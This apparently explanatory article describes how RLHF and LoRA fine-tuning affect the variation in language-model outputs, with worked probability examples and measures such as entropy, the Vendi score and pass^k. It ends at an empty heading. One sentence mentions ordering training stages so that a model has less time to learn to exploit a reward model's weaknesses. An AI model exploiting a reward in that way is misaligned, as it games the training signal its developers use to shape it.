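# RLHF and LoRA fine-tuning as ways to reduce variation in language model outputs

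## Why do language models give different answers, and what are RLHF and LoRA?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a request, it computes how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the software around it picks one piece after another until the answer is complete. The answer can therefore change when a request is repeated, or when it is reworded without changing its meaning, and both kinds of change count as output variation.

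Developers who want more consistent answers from a model often use one of two techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to produce outputs that score well with a second model, which has learned to predict what people prefer. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, unchanged. Researchers popularized RLHF to make models follow users' intentions and LoRA to save memory and storage, rather than to make answers repeatable.

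### From probabilities to an answer

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The LLaMa models, for instance, choose among about 32,000 of them. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model generates an answer. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it to the prompt and feeds the longer text back in. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

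The network first computes a raw score z for each token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the operator chooses when sending the request. Suppose a model that sorts insurance claims has three plausible first tokens, "approve", "refer" and "reject", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities depend on the temperature as follows (rounded).

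| Temperature | approve | refer | reject | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% | 39% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% | 77% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is the sum of the squared probabilities. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the software always takes the token with the highest score. At temperature 1 this model's answers contradict each other on about half of all repeated claims, although its scores never change.

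The effect compounds in longer answers. If the most likely token has a probability of 95 percent at each of twenty steps, the chance of getting it every time is only 36 percent. Many of the resulting texts will mean the same thing, so different wording is weak evidence that two answers differ in substance.

Training can change the order of the options, which temperature never does. If training stretched the scores to 4, 2 and 0, the model at temperature 1 would behave exactly as the original does at 0.5. If training changed them to 1, 2 and 0, "refer" would become the favorite. Two runs of the new model would still agree 51 percent of the time, so it would be just as variable as the old one but would usually give a different answer.

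### Five sources of variation

Random sampling is the most familiar source of variation. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times each to gpt-4o-mini and a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, the number of distinct texts was 98.7 percent of the number of runs for both models. At temperature 0, it was 24 percent for gpt-4o-mini and 9 percent for Llama, where perfect repetition would have given 3 to 5 percent. The study is small, has a single author, describes the Llama model inconsistently, and counts harmless rephrasing as a difference. These limitations may affect the exact percentages, but the gap between the two temperatures is too wide for them to explain.

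The wording of a request affects the output even with sampling switched off. When Nicholson swapped in synonyms at temperature 0, the share of distinct texts rose to 57 percent for gpt-4o-mini and 27 percent for Llama. Wording can also change decisions. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two language models rewrite consumer complaints about US financial firms in 36 styles, suggesting writers of different age, education, region and social status. The models were told to preserve every fact. Three automated systems then chose a remedy for each version. Two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about paying money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time, though this includes some run-to-run noise because each version went through its own call. Two auditing models flagged material changes of fact in 3.3 and 11.7 percent of the rewrites, but the disagreements persisted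 among those that neither flagged.

A model can answer an identical request differently even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which the hardware adds them. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave leading models of the time, including gpt-4o and claude-3.5, 500 questions distilled from real court cases at temperature 0. When asked the same question again, the models sometimes changed which party they said should win. Outsiders cannot tell which part of a closed service caused such a reversal, but they can more easily tell which items reverse. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over fixed options instead of writing text, judged the same items five times. Its probabilities often shifted slightly between passes,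 but its verdict flipped only on items whose average probability was within 0.1 of an even split.

Another source of variation is the training run. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a random seed determines them. Two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds will answer some requests differently. A developer who retrains every quarter will notice these differences, though a user who only uses one finished model will not.

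Lastly, the provider may replace the model with a new version. Many services offer an alias that always points to the newest release, so a customer who uses it may not know which model answered. The main runs in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* used the alias "jev-latest" and did not record the version. Only a separate stability test on the same day logged the version, which was 1.13.0 for all 2,250 requests.

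Training could in principle directly reduce the variation caused by sampling and wording, because it sets the probabilities from which the software draws and can teach a model to treat reworded requests alike. It can help with rounding errors only indirectly, by widening the gap between the best option and the next so that a tiny error no longer changes which one is chosen. It cannot remove the differences between training runs, since each further round of training brings its own random draws. It also cannot stop a provider from replacing the model. A fine-tuned model is itself a new version, and its answers may differ from those users got before.

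### Why deployers want steadier answers

Inconsistent answers matter in recruitment, where the EU AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) gave 572 CVs from 11 occupations to several models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models rated each CV on seven criteria that add up to a score between 0 and 100. The researchers repeated this seven times with nothing changed, then compared each run's shortlist with a reference shortlist of the five CVs with the highest average scores in each candidate pool. GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlists differed from the reference by 18.3 percent, or about one place in five, and GPT-6 Luna's by 29.6 percent, or about one and a half places in five.

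GPT-6.1 Sol's scores looked steady, with a standard deviation of only 1.43 points and a score of 0.987 out of 1 on a standard index of agreement between runs. But small variations and ties near the cut-off were enough to change who got through. The operator could not simply lower the temperature, because these models accept a custom temperature only when their reasoning mode is off.

Variation between runs is a serious obstacle for auditors. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or origin to a CV, between 3.7 and 14.8 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlisted candidates dropped out. Rerunning the model on unchanged CVs caused at least as many to drop out. An auditor who relies on one run could therefore mistake noise for discrimination, or miss discrimination that the noise hides.

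Equal treatment is itself a reason to reduce variation. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) notes, for example, that a warranty should cover the same things however the customer phrases the question, and that every client must receive identical financial disclosures. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of emergency-room triage and homeless services, points out that consistent treatment is also a standard criterion of procedural justice. It cautions that a judge can be perfectly consistent and still biased, which applies to every attempt to make a model more consistent.

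Variation is even less acceptable in automated pipelines, because no person reads the intermediate results. For instance, developers now use language models to grade the work of other models. In a spot check for *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, GPT-6 Luna graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. If a pipeline accepts or rejects work based on such verdicts, a second run could reverse about one decision in seven.

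### How developers train a model after the base model

A base model has learned only to predict text. Chaudhari and colleagues call the resulting problem an objective mismatch, because a model that is good at continuing documents won't necessarily do what a user wants. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to imitate example answers. Developers collect prompts x with example answers y and adjust the weights to maximize the sum of log p(y_t | x, y_<t), the log-probability of each token in the answer given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

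Preference training comes next in the classic sequence. Its best-known early form is the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and trained the model in three steps. First, for SFT, the contractors wrote example answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts. Second, they ranked several outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on those rankings to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Third, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. This last kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving far from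 the model as it was before the step began.

RLHF scores each answer separately, so the reward does not depend on whether two runs agree. If RLHF makes a model more consistent, this is a by-product of concentrating probability on answers that score well.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, but skips the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The pairs don't have to come from people. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in the open Olmo 3 family, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, had a 32-billion-parameter model write the preferred answers to 200,000 prompts and a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the same series write the rejected ones. The gain came from the contrast between the answers,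 as DPO on such pairs raised the average benchmark score of a development version from 70.3 to 72.9, whereas more SFT on the preferred answers alone lowered it to 64.5.

Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answer. Olmo 3's training used less data at each stage, with about 2.27 million examples for SFT, the 200,000 pairs for DPO, and roughly 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. A mathematics answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the reference solution, and code had to pass test cases. General chat has no such check, so another language model graded it, and this stage was therefore only partly RLVR.

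The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

A_i = r_i − mean(r)

If two of eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer has an A_i of +0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong answer has an A_i of −0.25 and becomes less likely. If all eight earn the same reward, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, so Ettinger and colleagues discarded such groups. The method therefore needs varied outputs, even though it shifts probability toward the successful ones.

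Developers vary both the training stages they use and their order. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using RLVR instead of RLHF because a program could check every prompt in the data, which avoided the need for a reward model whose errors might have dominated the training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes SFT, then a stage in which the model learns from a teacher's probabilities on text the model itself generated, then reinforcement learning that combines verifiers with RLHF reward models. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon put RLHF last of eight stages, which gives the model less time to learn to exploit the weaknesses of a soft, opinion-like reward. Their pipeline used no new human annotation, and they describe its RLHF reward as a judge on an open-ended objective, a looser use of "RLHF" than OpenAI's in 2022. A product described as "trained with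 RLHF" has usually had several other kinds of training too, any of which may account for how much its answers vary.

### What LoRA changes

Ordinary fine-tuning may alter every weight in the network. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to leave the weights alone and learn a correction. Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular tables, or matrices, which multiply the numbers passing through the network. LoRA replaces such a matrix W with

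W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer picks a small number for the rank r, and the constant α scales the correction. In GPT-3, where d and k can both be 12,288, a full matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold 98,304, or 1 for every 1,536 in the original. The adapter is the set of these small matrices across the whole model.

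Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If A also started at zero, neither matrix would receive a training signal. Because B is zero, their product is zero, so the adapted model initially has exactly the same output probabilities as the original, and adding an untrained adapter does not reduce variation. Any later change in the probabilities comes from the examples or rewards that the developer uses to train the adapter.

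With LoRA, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one customized GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customized versions, together with the shared original, would take about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. An operator can add the correction into W, which adds no extra time per answer, and can later subtract it and load another.

### A training objective and a way of storing the change

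RLHF sets a training objective, which is to increase the score from a reward model. LoRA is a parameterization, a way of representing the change in the weights. Hu and colleagues, who proposed LoRA, call it "agnostic to training objective". A developer can run RLHF and store the result in a LoRA adapter, or run it on all the weights, and the same choice exists for SFT, DPO and RLVR. Asking whether RLHF or LoRA makes a model more consistent therefore compares a training objective with a way of storing the result.

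When people say "we trained a LoRA", they usually mean that they ran SFT on a few hundred or thousand examples and stored the result in an adapter. Such a model differs from a commercial model trained with RLHF in its objective, data and parameterization, so a difference in output variation between the two can't be attributed to any one of these. A clean test of LoRA would use the same data and objective for two training runs, once with an adapter and once on all the weights.

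Even then, using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning can affect the results. A low-rank correction cannot express every change that full fine-tuning can, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) notes that LoRA often performs worse on complex tasks as a result. The review, which includes more than 3,000 original experiments, also finds that LoRA is highly sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of training steps. It cites earlier work in which LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning was. If a comparison uses the same learning rate for both methods, differences in the results may come from that choice rather than from the adapter.

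## How is output variation measured, and how does it differ from error?

To tell whether training has made a model steadier, researchers measure its output variation before and after, using its token probabilities, the texts it produces, or how often it succeeds. The same training can lower one measure and raise another, so a claim that a model has become "more consistent" means little unless readers know which measure was used.

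### Entropy and the branching factor

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over its options. For the next token it is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. H is zero when one token has all the probability. Exponentiating it gives an effective number of options, meaning the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. The insurance model with three possible first tokens has 2.8 effective options at temperature 2, 2.3 at temperature 1, 1.6 at 0.5 and exactly 1 at 0.

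Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, extend this to whole answers. They take the entropy of the complete answer, divide it by the number of tokens N, and exponentiate:

B = exp(H(answer) / N)

B is the branching factor, the effective number of next tokens available to the model at an average step. Listing every possible answer is impossible, so B is estimated from 50 sampled answers per prompt. For long answers, the estimate uses the average negative log-probability of the tokens the model chose, which takes less computation than the entropy and approaches it as the text grows. Fifty samples miss many rare answers, so the estimates are somewhat low.

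A model with a branching factor close to 1 can still produce many different texts. At a factor of 1.2, a 100-token answer has 1.2^100, or about 83 million, effective versions.

The branching factor also depends on the tokenizer, because a model that cuts text into fewer, longer tokens tends to get a lower value. Yang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing raw values across model families. Because the branching factor is an average, it doesn't show where the branching happens. A two-token answer with two equally likely choices at each step has a branching factor of 2. An answer with four equally likely first tokens and a fixed second token has the same branching factor, although all the variation comes from the first token.

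Models with the same branching factor can still differ in how much their results vary. Yang and colleagues tested two reasoning models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on science questions. Both had a branching factor of 1.23, but the standard deviation of their single-answer accuracy was 27.1 for the smaller model and 14.3 for the larger. Among models of similar size, a lower branching factor was associated with a smaller spread.

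### Distance in meaning and the Vendi score

Token probabilities treat every wording as a separate outcome. To compare meanings, researchers use a separate model to convert each sampled answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The semantic distance between two answers is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and a model's score is the average distance over all pairs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from models in the Olmo 3 family, which gives 120 pairs per prompt. They scored only the final answers, after removing the reasoning text.

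Average distance becomes less informative as variety grows. If a large sample falls into m equal-sized groups that have nothing in common, the average distance is 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from eight to sixteen raises it only from 0.88 to 0.94.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, doubles each time the number of such groups doubles. One first fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair of answers, with 1 for each answer compared with itself. The eigenvalues λ of K/n, which show how much of the table each independent pattern of similarity accounts for, are never negative and add up to 1. One can therefore treat them like probabilities and take the exponential of their entropy:

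Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

The result is an effective number of distinct answers. It ranges from 1, when all n answers are identical, to n, when no two resemble each other. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 when s is 0, about 1.22 when s is 0.9, and 1 when s is 1.

The score depends heavily on the similarity function. Sixteen paraphrases of one warranty explanation get the maximum score of 16 if only identical texts count as similar, but they would get a score of 1 if the function recognized their shared meaning perfectly. The score also does not measure quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing it with a separate quality measure.

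Rare answers have little effect on the Vendi Score. If 90 of 100 answers approve a claim and 10 reject it, and the two decisions count as wholly dissimilar, the score is only 1.38, even though one customer in ten gets the opposite decision. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces variants with an adjustable setting that gives rare items more weight when set low.

Embeddings can also miss contradictions. Karouzos and colleagues therefore ran a classifier that judges whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. The Olmo 3 reasoning model's answers to questions about contested values had 78 percent less semantic distance between them than the base model's, but the classifier found more contradiction than agreement among them. The researchers could not tell whether the model was expressing several legitimate views or contradicting itself.

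### When wording and meaning come apart

Pairwise agreement, used in the insurance example, is the probability that two answers to the same request match. It equals Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability of answer i. In a sample, it is estimated by the share of pairs that match. For example, ten runs with seven approvals and three referrals give 24 matching pairs out of 45, or 53 percent.

Measured variation depends on what counts as a match between outputs. For a claims decision, the natural choice is to compare verdicts and ignore wording, but free text has no equally obvious rule. One option is semantic entropy, which Yang and colleagues describe as grouping sampled answers by meaning and then computing the entropy over the groups.

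A model with lower token entropy can be less dependable. Suppose two models write 200-token letters about insurance claims. The first always writes the same letter except for one token, which is "approve" or "reject" with equal probability. Its branching factor is 2^(1/200), or about 1.003, yet two letters about the same claim agree on the decision only half the time. The second model always approves the claim but chooses between two equally good synonyms at twenty places. Its branching factor is higher, at about 1.07, and it can produce more than a million different letters, but the decision never changes.

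Real models show a similar separation. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 reasoning model's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in meaning than the base model's. A measure of varied word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the reasoning model, while semantic distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Steadily wrong or wrong in changing ways

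None of the measures so far takes account of whether an answer is correct. Statisticians connect variation to error by splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, but if it picked a different option each time, it would have variance as well.

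Researchers traditionally estimated bias and variance by retraining a model several times. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps one trained model fixed and usually draws at least 30 answers to each question. The variance it measures therefore comes from sampling and, in some tests, from changes to the examples in the prompt. The paper also reports the share of total error due to variance.

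If each answer scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, and the model is correct with probability p, the expected squared error is 1 − p. This is the sum of the squared bias, (1 − p)², and the variance, p(1 − p).

Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions. It gives the correct answer with probability 0.55 on the first and 0.45 on the second. Further training makes the more likely answer to each question even more likely, moving these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05.

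| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a correct answer, question 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Chance of a correct answer, question 2 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chance that two samples agree | 0.505 | 0.905 |
| Mean squared bias | 0.2525 | 0.4525 |
| Mean variance | 0.2475 | 0.0475 |

The model has become far more consistent but no more accurate. The variance fell by 0.20 and the squared bias rose by the same amount. Someone who asks the second question now gets the wrong answer 95 percent of the time, and asking again will rarely reveal the error. If each answer is a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.07 would have the same effect without any training.

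Karouzos and colleagues found a related effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When a model answered a question 16 times, its most frequent answer was often the misconception. Choosing that answer, which also removes variance, made every model they tested less accurate than taking the most likely token at each step.

The share of error due to variance is easy to misread because it can be high even when variance is low. With right-or-wrong scoring, the share equals the probability of a correct answer, so a model that is correct 95 percent of the time has a share of 95 percent but a variance of only 0.0475. Measuring bias also requires a known correct answer, so for open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could only report how much the answers' embeddings varied.

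### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Reliability, or repeated success at a task, requires answers to be both consistent and correct. If an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, succeeds at a task with probability p on each independent attempt, two measures describe k attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits programming, where tests can pick out a solution that works. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets only one attempt. Its agents handle requests from a simulated customer, and an attempt succeeds if it leaves the company's database in the correct final state and gives the customer all the necessary information. Another language model writes the customer's messages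 afresh each time, so pass^k also reflects changes in the customer's wording.

Suppose two agents both succeed on 80 percent of attempts. Agent A has an 80 percent chance of solving each task, while Agent B always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | 0.999997 | 0.80 |
| pass^8 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
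| Mean squared bias | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Mean variance | 0.16 | 0 |

Agent A is the better choice if someone can check the results and retry. Agent B is better if every attempt counts, particularly if the operator can identify the tasks it never solves and send them elsewhere.

These formulas apply to one task at a time. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that one must calculate the measure for each task before averaging the results. Putting the overall 80 percent into p^8 gives 0.17 for both agents, which is badly wrong for B.

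Real agents usually fall between these extremes. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of computer tasks. It solved about 78 percent of the tasks at least once but only about 36 percent every time, so roughly 42 percent had both successes and failures.

A higher pass^k does not prove that a model has become more accurate. In the earlier example with two questions, sharpening raises the average pass^8 from 0.005 to 0.33 while accuracy stays at 0.50. Pass@8 falls from 0.995 to 0.67 because the model now rarely answers the second question correctly. Reporting average success, pass@k and pass^k together shows this trade-off.

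*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^3 by average success to isolate consistency. A ratio of 1 means that the agent solves each task either every time or never. An agent that always solves the same 5 percent of tasks and never solves the rest would score 1.

Both pass measures ignore differences among failures. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, one agent failed every attempt at 18 tasks of one type, so its pass@3 and pass^3 were both 0. Yet its highest and lowest rewards for the same task differed by 0.202 on average.

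Studies may also calculate pass^k differently. Given c successes in n runs, Yao and colleagues compute the fraction of possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of business agents, gives this formula and a simpler one, (c/n)^k. For 16 successes in 20 runs, pass^8 is 0.10 by Yao and colleagues' formula and 0.17 by the simpler one. The simpler formula gives values that are too high on average, because a few extra successes by chance raise the result more than the same number of extra failures lower it.

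Repeating the same tasks many times can make any of these averages look more precise than it is. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. The standard error (the typical error of an estimate) of the average success rate was 0.025 when they treated the 400 attempts as independent, but 0.073 when they accounted for there being only 20 different tasks. More attempts would measure an agent's performance on those 20 tasks more precisely, but new tasks are needed to test whether its reliability extends beyond them.

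## What does the RLHF objective do to the probabilities?

The RLHF objective is the average score that the reward model gives to the language model's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model from which reinforcement learning starts. One can calculate the output probabilities that maximize this objective, and perfect training would produce them. They can make the outputs more or less varied than the reference model's, depending on which answers earn the reward.

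### Reward minus a penalty

For a given request, let q(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability, and r(y) the reward. The objective is

J = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.

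Without the KL penalty, the best solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that neither a flawless reward model nor a search through every possible text would prevent it.

The penalty leads to a different solution. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

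J = −β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / [q(y) exp(r(y)/β)])

The terms in square brackets don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

p*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

J now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is never negative, so J is highest when p equals p*. The optimum is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescaled, which is called exponential tilting.

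Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, a way of updating beliefs using evidence. The reference model is the prior belief, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and the tilted model is the updated belief. Under this interpretation, halving β counts the same evidence twice.

### Small reward gaps and large ratios

For any two answers a and b, Z cancels out:

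p*(a) / p*(b) = [q(a) / q(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

If a and b have the same reward, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model, for any β. This is common in RLVR, where every correct answer gets a reward of 1. The tilt then moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

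Unequal rewards have a much stronger effect. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference model but whose rewards differ by 0.1. At a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the answer with the higher reward becomes more than 10^43 times as likely as the other.

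The same arithmetic applies to rewards learned from human preferences. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first to the second. If 60 percent of raters prefer answer a to answer b, the odds are 1.5, and the tilt multiplies the ratio of a's probability to b's by 1.5^(1/β). This factor is 1.5 when β is 1, about 58 when β is 0.1, and about 4 × 10^17 when β is 0.01. A mild majority preference among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the model's output. Whether a given β is small depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying both β and the rewards by ten leaves the probabilities unchanged.

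β also settles the choice between a good answer that the reference model finds likely and a better one that it finds unlikely. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, the likelier answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05, and the better one had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The two should come out equally probable at β = 0.25/1.9, or about 0.13. The trained model did switch from the likelier to the better answer between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

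### When entropy falls and when it rises

The change in entropy follows from the same formula. Write λ for 1/β, so that λ = 0 is the untouched reference model and a larger λ means a stronger pull from the reward. As λ grows, each probability changes at the rate

dp*(y)/dλ = p*(y) (r(y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward under p*. Answers with above-average rewards gain and the rest lose. Putting this into the formula for entropy gives

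dH/dλ = −Σ p*(y) (r(y) − r̄) log p*(y) = −Cov(r, log p*)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since log p* equals log q + λr minus a constant, the expression splits into two terms:

dH/dλ = −Cov(r, log q) − λ Var(r)

The variance term can only lower entropy, and it matters more as λ grows. The covariance term lowers entropy when the reward is higher for answers the reference model is already likely to give, and raises it when the reward is higher for unlikely answers.

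Suppose the insurance model handles two claims, with β = 0.5. On claim 1, the reference model is most likely to approve, but the reward model scores referral highest. On claim 2, the reference model approves nine times out of ten, but the reward model scores referral and rejection equally high and approval low. Multiplying the probabilities of the rewarded options by exp(2), or about 7.4, and rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1 gives the following results. Entropy is in nats, which use natural logarithms.

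| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference probabilities (approve, refer, reject) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Rewards | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Tilted probabilities | 0.17, 0.76, 0.07 | 0.55, 0.23, 0.23 |
| Entropy before and after | 1.03 → 0.69 | 0.39 → 1.00 |
| Chance that two runs agree, before and after | 38% → 61% | 82% → 40% |

On claim 2, the objective works as intended, since the average reward rises from 0.10 to 0.45. But a customer who submits the claim twice is now more likely than not to get two different decisions. The reference model usually made the same decision, but that decision had a low reward.

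Entropy does not have to move in one direction as the pull of the reward increases.

| β | Entropy, claim 1 | Entropy, claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.03 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

As β shrinks, entropy on claim 1 first rises very slightly, because the favored option is not the most likely one at the start, and then falls to almost zero. On claim 2, entropy peaks at 1.10 when β is about 0.35 and all three options are equally likely. It then falls toward 0.69, the entropy of an even split between two options. However small β becomes, the model will keep choosing between referral and rejection at random, because they have the same reward. A developer who wants the same decision every time would have to give one of them a higher reward.

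### How this differs from lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature also concentrates probability, but it keeps the options in the same order. For a single-token answer, it replaces q(y) with q(y)^(1/T), rescaled to sum to 1. On claim 1, a temperature of about 0.36 lowers the reference model's entropy to 0.69, the same as the tilted model's. The probabilities are then 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, so the model usually approves the claim, whereas the tilted model usually refers it.

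The difference affects accuracy. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no questions, sharpening left mean accuracy at 0.50. A tilt with a reward of 1 for the correct answer and a β of 0.5 raises the chances of a correct answer from 0.55 and 0.45 to 0.90 and 0.86, for a mean accuracy of 0.88. The answers also become more consistent, with two samples agreeing 79 percent of the time instead of about 50.

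The two operations coincide when the reward is itself a measure of how likely the reference model finds the text. If r(y) = α log q(y), then exp(r(y)/β) = q(y)^(α/β), and the optimum becomes

p*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β)

A temperature of β/(α + β) would produce the same result. If α equals β, training would only halve the temperature. For longer answers the match is approximate, because the software applies temperature one token at a time, while the tilt reweights complete answers.

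### Do human raters prefer predictable text?

A real reward model never scores likelihood alone, but likelihood may be part of what it has learned to score. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and cites psychological research suggesting that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. In the paper's model, the reward is the answer's true usefulness plus α log q(y), so training favors useful answers and also sharpens the distribution, as lowering the temperature would. When many answers are equally useful, as with jokes or stories, only the sharpening changes their relative probabilities.

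*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, annotators tended to rate as more helpful the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 using those from GLM 4.5. The paper also reports checks on other preference datasets.

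This is good evidence that raters favor some of the same text that base models assign high probability, but it is weaker evidence that raters are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or tone, and the better-written one may be more likely under a base model. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect real quality. The estimate also can't be used directly in the exponent 1 + α/β, because it refers to log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. RLHF also usually starts from a model that has had SFT, not from the base model. If raters favor text that is typical of the base model, training will push the SFT model toward that text, which resembles lowering the temperature only to the extent that the same text is likely under both models.

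More data from the same raters would not remove such a preference. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) observes that even a perfectly estimated reward would preserve it. The paper also disputes that narrowing is inevitable, because with some models and datasets the outputs are more varied than the text they are supposed to resemble. Developers who take their preferences from another model, as Olmo 3's developers did, would need to test that model's preferences separately.

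### Does the objective aim at a single answer?

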